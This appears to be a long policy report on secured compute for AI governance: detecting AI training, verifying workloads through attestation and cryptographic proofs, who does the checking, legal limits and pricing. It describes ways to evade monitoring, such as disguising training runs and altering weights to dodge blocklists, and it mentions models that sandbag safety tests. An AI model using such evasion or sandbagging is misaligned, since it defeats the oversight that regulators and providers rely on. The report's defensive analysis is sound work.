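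These readings come from software on the machine, so whoever controls that software could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models the classifier was not trained on. But they tested only one GPU, and a provider would have to fit and guard a probe on every chip it wanted to monitor.

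A single meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a sonar method for following a faint tone as its pitch drifts. The paper uses it to follow the rhythm of training, which speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks become congested. The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two meter readings a second. However, all the power data were simulated, and because the method detects only the rhythm, other software that repeats a similar cycle can also set it off.

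### Customers who hide what they run

Jiang and colleagues were looking for technical faults rather than cheating, but the three detection experiments from 2026 also tested disguised training. The figures below are for the most effective disguises.

| Study | Ordinary jobs | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule aimed at this disguise |
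| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to detect them. The classifier always detected disguises it had been trained on, and it caught an average of 92% of training hidden by kinds of disguise it had not been trained on. The low figures in the table come from a test in which the evader knew how the previous classifier worked. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, which was much harder to hide because the communication between chips is also visible.

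Disguising a training run is expensive. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods cut training speed by 28% to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the most effective method didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from each calculation. A small real training run using that method needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. For a frontier developer, that could mean tens of millions of dollars and months of delay, but someone fine-tuning a model on eight H100s for a week would hardly notice. At $2 per chip-hour, a 69% cut in speed would raise that person's bill from about $2,700 to $8,700.

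Seferis and Fist propose a classifier that is hard to fool. It measures a job's total operations, the rate at which the job performs them, and the speed of the links between its servers. If all three exceed their limits, the classifier labels the job as training, and if only one or two do, it labels the job as potentially training. A customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the calculations that training requires, so a large training run always exceeds at least one limit.

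This simplicity causes more false alarms, because large inference services and scientific simulations would also count as possible training, and someone would have to investigate them. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect only a few companies to be affected. Their suggested limit for one job is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would take 1,000 H100s about five weeks at 34% utilisation and eight H100s almost twelve years.

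### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, including 20 training runs that it must report. Its classifier flags 95% of the reportable jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable jobs | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other jobs | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |

The provider catches 19 of the 20 reportable jobs but also raises 499 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of the flagged jobs are reportable. The share is this low because ordinary jobs outnumber reportable ones by 499 to 1. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the provider would still get about 305 false alarms and only about 20 true ones. For half the alarms to be true, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about 0.2% of ordinary jobs.

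Checking a job repeatedly helps if the errors are independent. If the provider investigated only jobs that failed two independent tests, it would have 18 true alarms and 25 false ones. But a scientific program that looks like training in one check will probably look like it in the next. Kimpson and colleagues allowed for this by simulating whole days and setting the false-alarm rate for the entire run. With one false alarm per 1,000 runs, they still caught at least 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise. Those rates would mean about 17 true alarms and 10 false ones in the example, if they held outside a simulation.

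The provider can solve this more simply with compute accounting. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs tens of thousands of chips, so billing records can rule out almost every job before the classifier starts. If 100 jobs remain, including all 20 reportable ones, the original classifier flags 19 of the reportable jobs and 4 of the others, so error rates of a few per cent are tolerable for frontier training.

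Job size can't be used to identify small malicious users, because thousands of honest jobs are the same size as theirs. No existing classifier can recognise criminal jobs with 95% accuracy, but even that accuracy would leave too many false alarms. If 100 jobs in a million were criminal, the classifier would flag 95 of them along with almost 50,000 honest ones. An investigator who spent an hour on each flagged job would need about 25 years of full-time work.

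### Scale and type don't reveal intent

A bank that trains a model to detect fraud and a gang that trains one to clone voices use the same operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers called matrices. Training and inference also share these operations, so classifiers use differences in timing and communication to tell them apart. These differences show how a job is organised but not its purpose, which depends on the data and on what people do with the result.

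Harmful inference is especially hard to recognise. A model uses about as much power to write a fraudulent email as to write a reply to a customer, and it produces the same kind of network traffic. The provider can estimate only how much the model might have written. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses the standard estimate that generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters. Eight H100s at peak 16-bit speed could therefore generate at most about 40,000 tokens a second with a 100-billion-parameter model, whatever the text is used for.

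Outward signs can reveal an offence when the kind of work is itself suspicious. Criminals who take over someone's cloud account often use it to mine cryptocurrency, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned to distinguish mining, among other workloads, from AI training. If a company that normally runs a small website suddenly keeps 500 GPUs busy day and night, it has probably been hacked or changed its business, and the provider could find out which by phoning the company. These checks protect customers, so honest customers have little reason to object.

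Finer measurements can reveal more, but they reduce privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A provider that recorded such signals to look for crime would be doing an intrusive check and would hold data that a thief might want. Readings taken once a second, or of a building's total power, carry much less of this risk. To learn more about a job without this kind of surveillance, the provider would need the customer to supply attested proofs about its code and data.

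### Reinforcement learning blurs the categories

Most of the classifiers treat training and inference as different activities. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models at mathematics, programming and other tasks, combines them. The model generates many attempts, called rollouts, at a problem. A program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make the successful ones more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers generate rollouts with the same software that serves ordinary users.

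The share of training in such a run depends on what the provider counts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides the operations for a model with *N* parameters and rollouts totalling *T* tokens as follows:

- generating the rollouts takes 2*NT*
- comparing them with an earlier version of the model takes another 2*NT*, if the developer includes this step
- updating the weights takes 6*NT*.

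Updates therefore account for 60% of the operations, or 75% without the comparison. But *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generating rollouts took more than 95% of the running time when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more. Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch data from memory for each one, which leaves much of its computing power unused. A provider that samples a random minute of such a run will usually see inference.

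In some training loops, updates are a tiny part of the work by either measure. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* describes training a small model to suggest ideas to a much larger one, whose weights never change. For each problem, the large model writes 1,024 answers and a judge scores them all before the small model is updated once. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) proposes measuring the share of all operations used for updates. To calculate that share, a provider would need the model sizes and token counts, which it can't see from outside.

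None of the 2026 detection experiments reports a test on reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure each five-second recording of training contained at least one complete update, and Kimpson and colleagues looked for a cycle that repeats roughly once a second. A reinforcement learning run with long answers might go for minutes without an update. It may still have a recognisable rhythm, because chips that finish their rollouts early have to wait for the slowest. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish stood idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. A classifier could probably learn this pattern from longer recordings, but idle chips cost money, so developers have a commercial reason to remove it.

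*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Counting all operations would avoid the problem, since the total is the same whatever a provider calls the work. But a company running a popular chatbot on 38,000 H100s could then reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days without training anything. Crossing a threshold based on the total would therefore be a reason to ask the customer questions, but not evidence that someone had built a new model.

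## Who verifies what runs on shared hardware

Providers of secured compute are supposed to seal their machines so that not even their own staff can look inside, and also to check that customers aren't using the machines to cause harm. These goals conflict because confidential computing hides criminal workloads as well as honest ones. From the outside, providers can tell only a job's size and general type.

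Heim and colleagues describe a way to verify facts about a workload without revealing its code, weights or data. The customer's machine establishes a specific fact inside its trusted execution environment, signs it and sends it to a verifier, such as the provider or a regulator. The fact might be that the model is on an approved list, that it passed a particular safety test, or that a training run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In 2024 this was mostly a plan for research, but researchers have since built several parts of it.

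### From a claim to a decision

Suppose a cloud provider accepts a model on its large clusters only if a test shows that the model doesn't give useful help with biological weapons. A start-up wants to rent 64 GPUs for its own model. The start-up won't show anyone the model's weights, and the auditor won't release the test questions because developers could then train their models on the answers.

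Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for parties who distrust each other in this way. In their version the final proof goes to a person using the model. With the cloud provider in that person's place, it would work like this:

1. The start-up claims that its model passes the test. The auditor and the regulator have already agreed on the test program and the questions, and published a fingerprint of each.
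2. A protected machine starts from software that anyone can inspect. It creates a new encryption key and sends out an attestation report containing the public half. The start-up and the auditor check the report, then send the weights and the questions in a form that only this machine can decrypt.
3. The machine runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the rest of the software. The test produces a single score.
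4. The machine signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions to the score, and publishes it in a public log.
5. The start-up rents its 64 GPUs. Protected software on the rented machines calculates the fingerprint of the weights, compares it with the log, and stops if the two differ.
6. The provider receives a signed message that its machines are running the tested model. It checks the signature, the software and the score, and then lets the job continue or shuts it down.

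The provider learns the score and the model's fingerprint. The fingerprint identifies any publicly available model and shows when two customers are running the same one. The protected software could avoid revealing this by sending the provider only a yes or no.

The start-up gives up some freedom under this arrangement. A customer who controlled all the software on a rented machine could load the tested model, obtain the proof and then swap in another model. The provider therefore has to require a layer of checking software that the customer can't change, and someone independent has to inspect that layer for security flaws.

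A valid proof shows only that a model got a certain score on certain questions, not that the model is safe. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately do badly on tests. A model that hid its knowledge of biology from the auditor would still get a valid certificate.

A proof of total compute could use the chips' built-in counters. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chipmakers designed these for debugging and that anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Each machine would sign its count, and the verifier would add up the counts. A customer might leave some machines out, but the provider knows how many it rented out. If it rented out 1,000 chips and receives signed counts for 800, it can ask about the other 200.

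### Lists of approved and forbidden models

Cloud companies already check files against lists of digital fingerprints. Google looks for known images of child sexual abuse this way (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). A provider could likewise keep a list of fingerprints of forbidden models, such as stolen ones, and use protected software to block them from loading.

A blocklist of model fingerprints would stop only careless users. A criminal could change one weight out of billions by a tiny amount, which would barely change the model's behaviour but would give it a fingerprint that is not on the list. Quantising or fine-tuning a model also changes its fingerprint, and honest customers often do both.

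If shared hardware runs only models on an approved list, a criminal can't get an unapproved model to run by altering its file, because the altered file isn't on the list either. But this burdens honest customers, because every model they modify also needs approval. A student who fine-tunes a model on Monday and again on Tuesday has two unlisted models and needs approval for both.

Schnabl and colleagues solve part of this problem. In their protocol, a protected machine can quantise the model and sign a statement that the smaller copy came from the original. Anyone who trusts the original has a reason to accept the copy, but the copy may perform differently. In their trial, a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 correctly answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit copy, which also had room for longer inputs.

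Fine-tuning is harder to handle because it can remove a model's safeguards. *Beyond Training* concludes that checks built into a model fail against someone who fine-tunes it. A fine-tuned model therefore needs its own test, even if it comes with a signed statement that it descends from an approved model.

A verifier could also compare how models calculate instead of comparing files. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) mentions TOPLOC, a method that records features of a model's internal calculations so that someone with a copy of the model can check them approximately. A similar check might detect a slightly altered copy of a forbidden model. But many harmless models are derived from the same freely downloadable ones, so a check loose enough to catch disguised copies would probably flag some of the harmless ones too.

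Approved lists work best when the operator offers a fixed service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such a service from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which publishes the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions, belongs on the list because it can change a model's behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

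For customers who rent raw machines, a rule that only approved models may run seems reasonable only for very large clusters or for models with known dangerous abilities. Requiring approval for everything would drive away researchers and small companies. But exempting other uses means that a criminal group running a downloaded model on eight chips would never have its model checked against the approved list.

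### What the proofs cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their protocol on one of Amazon's protected environments, which at the time had no GPU. It generated 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary GPU generated 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. A safety test of a million tokens would therefore take about six days and cost $58 in the protected environment, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

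The paper's summary puts the protected environment at 2.2 times the cost of a CPU and 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but the second figure compares an unprotected CPU with the GPU. At the paper's own prices, the protected environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Most of that cost came from using CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, but Asad and Grunseid measured only small slowdowns on well-configured GPUs, which suggests a far lower cost. Their tests on eight GPUs did not count the time attestation takes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had listed support for several GPUs as missing only two months before those tests.

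Several companies already sell confidential inference, including Tinfoil and Venice, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). These services mainly assure customers that nobody else can read their prompts. *Beyond Training* examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none issues a certificate linking each answer to the model that produced it. Three of the four have offered reports of model test results, but none of the three signs the results cryptographically. For inference on a single server, the main thing missing is a product built for this purpose, since the hardware is fast enough.

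All these methods rely on the chipmaker's keys and the guards at the data centre, but purely mathematical proofs need neither. The operator first publishes a short number that commits it to a particular set of model weights. It then turns the whole calculation into a huge set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. A verifier can check the proof without repeating the calculation or having the weights.

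Such proofs used to be very slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. Solberg's system proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, using one GPU. For a given model size and number of tokens, it is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM.

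Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, is about 135 mebibytes in size and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It applies to a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies from machine to machine. In one test, this version's first choice of token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time.

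Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. Solberg describes a rival system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that keeps weights hidden and has proved inference on a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. It can serve only a limited number of batches before its protection runs out. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes the batch limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter.

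A fiftyfold overhead is too much for proving every answer but practical for spot checks. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 5% to the computing work. If a customer secretly used a forbidden model for 1% of a million answers, a thousand random checks would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all the forbidden answers. For the checks to work, the customer would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the verifier would pick.

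*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster way to check inference. The method records a whole calculation on a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference on the same model. The verifier then inspects only the values along a path through the network, which gives a weaker guarantee than a proof of the whole calculation.

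Proofs about training remain much less practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 131 seconds to prove a sample of 512 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters, after about half an hour spent committing to the weights. At that rate, proving a training run on a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years. The work could be split among many machines, but they would cost far more than the training run.

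A less demanding approach is to replay parts of the training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Shavit in which chips regularly save fingerprints of the partly trained weights. Inspectors then repeat selected stretches of training on a cluster that both sides trust and check that the fingerprints match. The idea still needs research, and the two sides would have to agree on a cluster.

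It is also hard to prove that a customer did not run a forbidden model. The customer can prove that an approved model produced a million answers while running a forbidden one on the next machine. The verifier can rule this out only by accounting for all the customer's chip time, so even with the best cryptography, someone has to know which chips the customer had.

### Who could do the checking

Five kinds of organisation could act as verifiers. None of them sees everything, and each has an incentive either to overlook problems or to inspect more than it should.

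| Verifier | What it can see | Whom it must trust | Its conflict of interest | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Identity, chip-hours, power, traffic and signed proofs | The chipmaker's keys and the auditor's tests | It earns money from the customer and may own part of it or compete with it | Regulators and outside auditors |
| Chipmaker | Attestation reports sent to its checking service | Its own suppliers, and the guards at each data centre | Strict rules could cost it sales | Security researchers and rival chipmakers |
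| Independent auditor | Test results, plus whatever records its contract covers | The chipmaker, and the provider's records | The company it examines often pays it | The body that accredits it |
| Government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Records that companies supply | It may want to spy, punish critics or favour national firms | Courts, legislators and the press |
| International body | Sites and chips that states declare | States to declare everything and let inspectors in | Its members compete with each other | Member states, through shared methods and open designs |

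The provider is best placed to notice missing chips and is the only party that can stop a job immediately, but it sometimes also makes the hardware that produces the proofs. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both owned the machine and vouched for it. That is acceptable when a customer wants to convince Amazon of something, but less so when Amazon has to convince a regulator.

Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Intel can verify one of Google Cloud's confidential services before the customer's encryption keys are released. This means the cloud provider doesn't decide whether its own service passes, but customers have to trust Intel, which makes the protected processors involved.

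Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. A regulator could then choose which maker to trust or, more strictly, require all the results to agree. Using several systems makes fraud harder, but it also makes the weights and test questions easier to steal, because breaching any one system is enough to leak them.

Under FedRAMP, the American government's security programme for cloud services, independent assessors already examine a provider's controls, and the provider usually hires them. They check how well the provider protects data, not what its customers run. Still, the programme suggests that cloud companies will open their records when a big enough buyer insists.

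A stricter audit would include surprise visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues put these measures at the highest level of their framework, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses, and say that level isn't yet feasible. The review found in April 2026 that American, British and European policies on AI training all relied on figures reported by the companies themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only with the developers' agreement.

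The usual model for international checks is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which counts declared nuclear material, visits sites and takes environmental samples. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre with existing technology, but they couldn't be there all the time, and they couldn't tell by looking at the chips what they had run. They would also need signed records of what the chips ran, and chips that states on both sides trusted to produce those records.

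For ordinary commercial clouds, it makes sense to divide the work of verification. An auditor accredited by the regulator would run the tests, the hardware would sign the results, the provider would match them with its list of chips, and the regulator would inspect the provider. Fraud would then usually need help from more than one of them. This arrangement wouldn't protect against a government that controls both the data centre and the auditors. *Beyond Training* rated twenty ways of overseeing inference and found none adequate when a highly capable state runs the service.

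### When the provider is its own customer

Google uses much of its AI compute for its own work, and Meta uses nearly all of its compute that way, so no outside customer has to prove anything about that work. If checks applied only to rentals, the companies with the most compute could avoid them by calling their work internal. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover internal work and rentals.

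Partnerships cause a similar problem. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that stops a partner's training run loses rental income and reduces the value of its own investment. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain when the developer progresses quickly.

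A provider's incentives reverse when its customer is a rival. Google and SpaceX, for example, compete with Anthropic while renting chips to it. A provider that decides which models may run could delay a competitor's launch by asking for one more test. It could also learn from usage records when a rival has begun a large training run. Someone other than the provider should therefore set the rules and judge unclear cases, leaving the provider to carry out the decisions.

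Heim and colleagues propose spot checks of providers, licences that a government can withdraw, protection for whistleblowers, and antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. A public register of chip sales would also help, since an inspector could compare the chips a company bought with those it declares.

These measures would make large frauds risky, because thousands of chips generate purchase records and power bills, and employees know about them. They would do less about a provider that asks its best customer few questions. A regulator could check for this by sending the same test case to several providers under different names, as researchers have done with firms that set up shell companies.

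### Search, speech and encryption

The U.S. Constitution limits what a government can make cloud providers do. Lu examines the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects people and companies from being forced to say things.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and those who act for it. A company may search its own service for its own reasons, but one that searches mainly to help the police becomes a government agent. Courts use different tests to decide whether a company is an agent. In *United States v. Bebris*, Facebook's brief statement that it had its own business reasons for scanning was enough to show that it wasn't one. In *United States v. Miller*, Google wasn't an agent because the law obliged it to report images of child abuse that it found but didn't oblige it to look for them.

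Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's proposed 2024 rule would probably have passed this test, since it asked providers to report only training runs they knew about. A law requiring providers to inspect customers' training data would be much less likely to pass the test. The big providers don't appear to do this now, so they could hardly claim to be doing it for business reasons.

An automatic alarm may also not be enough to let investigators open a customer's files. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that investigators exceeded their authority by opening files that software had flagged but no employee had looked at. Two others allowed it, one of them because Google's matching system was so reliable. A workload classifier whose alarms are mostly false would have trouble meeting that standard.

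The most useful distinction is between records and contents. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the telephone numbers a person dials, because the phone company records them for its own purposes. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and billing data the same way, and to protect encrypted weights and training data much more strongly.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption creates no right to privacy, just as writing in a foreign language doesn't. Lu replies that an encryption key works more like a lock, and that the Supreme Court has since shown more concern for digital privacy, as in its rulings on mobile phones. No court has settled whether encryption creates a right to privacy for data in the cloud.

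Under the First Amendment, the government may require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this isn't too burdensome. A report that a customer used 10<sup>25</sup> operations in May would qualify, but courts might apply a stricter test to a report that the customer's model "could aid cyberattacks", because that is a judgement. A rule based on signed test scores would probably be legally safer than one that asks providers for their opinion.

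If customers hold their own keys, a provider could decrypt their data only by building a back door. Lu's boldest argument is that forcing a company that promises privacy to write one would force it to express a message it rejects, because courts have often treated computer code as a form of speech. A back door into every customer's data would also be far too broad for its purpose, and criminals could get around it by adding their own encryption.

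This argument is weaker than the one about records. Some legal scholars say that code that only performs a function isn't speech. In the best-known test case, the FBI demanded in 2016 that Apple write software to unlock a killer's phone, but the case ended without a ruling because the FBI got in another way. The practical objection is stronger than the constitutional one, because thieves could also use a back door, and it would destroy the security that attracts customers to secured compute.

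Attested proofs avoid the back door because the provider never holds a key. Lu thinks courts would see them as a lighter burden. But they don't entirely remove the constitutional question, because a law that made every customer prove something about encrypted data would still demand information about its contents, however little each proof revealed.

### Political misuse and the power of a few firms

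A system that can block dangerous models can block others too. A government might add an opposition party's campaign tool or a foreign competitor's model to the forbidden list. It might start with biological weapons and later extend the list to encryption software or satire. Once the checking software is on every machine, the government would need only a software update to extend the list.

To guard against this, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose in *Interim Report* putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. Changing the rules would require signatures from a fixed number of parties. If five of seven governments had to sign, for example, any three could block a change.

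Such a chip might stop working unless its owner installed updates every few months, which would let the signatories impose ever stricter rules. Petrie and colleagues would therefore let owners return at any time to a minimal set of rules, such as only a limit on cluster size. A criminal could do the same, but could then run only small clusters. The design would also be open to inspection and would send no reports without the owner's knowledge. It needs several years of development, so for now the law has to provide the protection.

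The concentration of compute makes misuse more serious. If the five American hyperscalers all used the same list, a developer wrongly placed on it would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere. Each company might copy the others' refusals as a precaution, so this could happen without collusion. Four of the five also develop their own models, so they would be setting the terms on which their competitors could operate.

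The best answer to these fears is to collect less information, because nobody can misuse what was never collected. Providers would check identity and usage for every customer above a modest size, and ask only the largest customers for proofs about their models. Lu admits that the scheme becomes less useful the less regulators learn. In particular, it would give them little insight into small malicious users.

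Warrants would require investigators to persuade a judge before looking at a customer's data. They work less well with confidential computing than with email, because the provider can hand over only encrypted files. Investigators would have to get the key from the customer or ask the provider to stop the job. Stopping the job wouldn't reveal its contents, but it could still prevent harm.

Refused customers also need a way to appeal to someone outside the provider. Appeals need to be quick, because a start-up that loses its cluster for six weeks may go bankrupt before it wins its case. Heim and colleagues mention milder measures than a complete ban, such as slowing a customer's access during a review. A provider could also pause a job and save its state, so the customer is delayed but doesn't lose any work.

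Published statistics would help outsiders notice abuse. Each provider could report how many customers it refused, how many appealed and how many won. If one company refused 40 customers in a year and lost two appeals, while another of similar size refused 400 and lost 150, journalists and legislators would have reason to question the second company. The figures would leave out government demands that come with a secrecy order, so a court or a legislative committee would have to review those.

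## Why companies would pay for secured compute and providers would sell it

American cloud providers have no general legal duty to check who their customers are, so for now secured compute will spread only if somebody finds it worth paying for. Customers pay for security that protects their own data and models, but they don't pay a provider to turn criminals away, because that benefits other people.

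### What customers are buying

Heim and colleagues note that large providers already spend heavily on security because clients trust them with sensitive data. Each client gets more protection than it could afford alone.

Some of the demand for secured compute comes from regulation. American rules on health records (HIPAA) and arms-related data (ITAR) require data centres to take precautions with that information. ITAR has no official certificate for clouds, so many providers hire auditors certified under FedRAMP. FedRAMP approval also helps a provider win government contracts.

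Confidential computing goes further by stopping the provider's own staff from reading a customer's work. Lugani and Narjala quote an executive at Symphony, which serves financial institutions, as saying that moving such customers to a cloud service "would have been impossible" without it. Lugani and Haridas (2025), in *How Confidential Computing lays the foundation for trusted AI*, report that Swift, which carries banks' payment messages, is exploring a fraud-detection model that could learn from many banks' records while keeping each bank's data private. Google employees wrote both announcements and had reason to pick satisfied customers, but the benefit they describe is plausible.

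It does little to keep compute from malicious users. A bank that moves its work from its own machines to Google's doesn't reduce the compute available to fraudsters, who couldn't rent the bank's machines anyway. The move helps only indirectly: when chips are in short supply, it leaves fewer for GPU clouds that don't check their customers. It would make more difference if the students, start-ups and small businesses that fund those clouds moved, but they usually have less to protect.

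### What confidential machines cost

Confidential computing is the part of secured compute with a published price. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists separate hourly surcharges for the GPU, the processor cores and the memory. On a machine with one H100, these are $0.98, $0.07 and $0.05, or $1.10 in total. The same machine without confidential computing costs $10.98 an hour in Iowa, according to the price tracker CloudPrice's *a3-highgpu-1g*, so confidential computing adds 10%.

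Microsoft charges no more for its confidential H100 machine than for the ordinary one in the one region where both prices are public. CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* (confidential) and *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5* (ordinary) both list $6.98 an hour. The confidential machine lacks accelerated networking, is limited to 30,000 disk operations a second instead of 100,000, and is available in only four regions, compared with 28.

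Specialist providers charge less. Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace* offers a confidential H100 for $3.08 an hour with a 24-hour minimum, or $2.38 if reserved. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that smaller clouds were renting out ordinary H100s for $2.74 in mid-October 2026, when the median advertised price was $3.53. For the newer B300, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied market price of $10.85 in late November.

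| Confidential offer | Price per hour | Ordinary price per hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, one H100 | $12.08 | $10.98 | +10% |
| Microsoft, one H100 | $6.98 | $6.98 | None |
| Phala, one H100 | $3.08 | $2.74 (market) | +12% |
| Phala, one B300 for at least a month | $8.50 | $10.85 (market) | −22% |

The last two rows compare one seller with a market figure, and rental terms differ, so Phala's low B300 price doesn't mean security saves money. The prices also don't account for lost speed. In the tests on Google's H100s described earlier, protection cut output by 15% to 17.5%. At Google's prices, the same amount of work would cost 29% to 33% more with protection, although better settings might reduce this.

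The choice of seller affects the price of compute far more than the choice of a confidential machine. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and as much as $12.29 at hyperscalers. A Google customer pays $1.10 an hour more for a confidential machine, but would save $8.24 an hour by moving to a smaller cloud that charges $2.74. Large customers negotiate discounts, so the gap is narrower for them.

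A clinic that kept one H100 busy all year with patient records would pay Google a surcharge of about $9,600 for confidential computing. If a leak would cost the clinic $5 million, the surcharge is worth paying when confidential computing cuts the yearly chance of a leak by at least 0.2 percentage points. But if the clinic could instead rent an ordinary machine at $2.74 an hour, Google's confidential machine would cost $82,000 a year more and would have to cut the risk by 1.6 points. An insurer could make confidential computing worth buying by charging less to cover protected machines, if it had evidence that they leak less often.

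Most published offers suit inference and fine-tuning rather than frontier training. Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* describes a machine with a single GPU. Phala lists up to eight H200s at a time and gives quotes for larger clusters.

None of these machines counts as secured compute unless the seller also checks its customers.

### Apple, Tinfoil and the evidence of uptake

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It ran only in Apple's own data centres until June 2026, when Apple announced that it would also use Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires that administrators get no privileged access to running machines, that outside researchers can inspect the software, and that Apple's devices trust only software Apple has approved.

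Apple also keeps a ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system, and any change to an old entry can be detected. The ledger makes it harder to use a stolen signing key to pass off another machine as genuine. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation that relies on two independent vendors.

The deal is good evidence that strong security can bring a cloud provider work that a customer would otherwise do in its own buildings. But Apple's data centres were never open to fraudsters, so the deal does little to reduce the compute that malicious users can rent.

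Tinfoil, a start-up, sells the same kind of privacy to individuals and small companies. In *Launch HN*, a founder writing as FrasiertheLion (2025) offered chat with freely downloadable models for $20 a month and developer access for $2 per million tokens. Customers can check that the protected machine runs the code Tinfoil has published.

Commenters doubted that many customers fall between those who insist on their own machines and those who take whatever is cheap. Some expected hyperscalers to take over the market. One of Tinfoil's team replied that confidential computing would become a commodity and that the company would compete on security and ease of use. Another commenter pointed out that corporate buyers want audit certificates as well as cryptography, and Tinfoil was still working on its first certificate. Tinfoil's *Pricing* still listed both services in November 2026, so the company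 has survived for at least eighteen months.

The IDC (2025) survey mentioned earlier gives a more optimistic picture, with three-quarters of organisations using or piloting confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology, sponsored the survey, according to the Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative*. The figure also gives every organisation equal weight, so a bank that protects one database counts as much as a company that protects thousands of GPUs.

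Confidential computing sales have fallen well short of an early forecast. PR Newswire's *Confidential Computing Market Could Reach US$54 Billion in 2026* put the market at about eight times the $6.48 billion that GII Research's *Confidential Computing Market* estimates for that year, though the two may define the market differently. GII Research expects the market to grow 16% in 2026, whereas the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Unless confidential GPUs are growing much faster than the rest of the confidential computing market, they are probably a shrinking share of AI compute.

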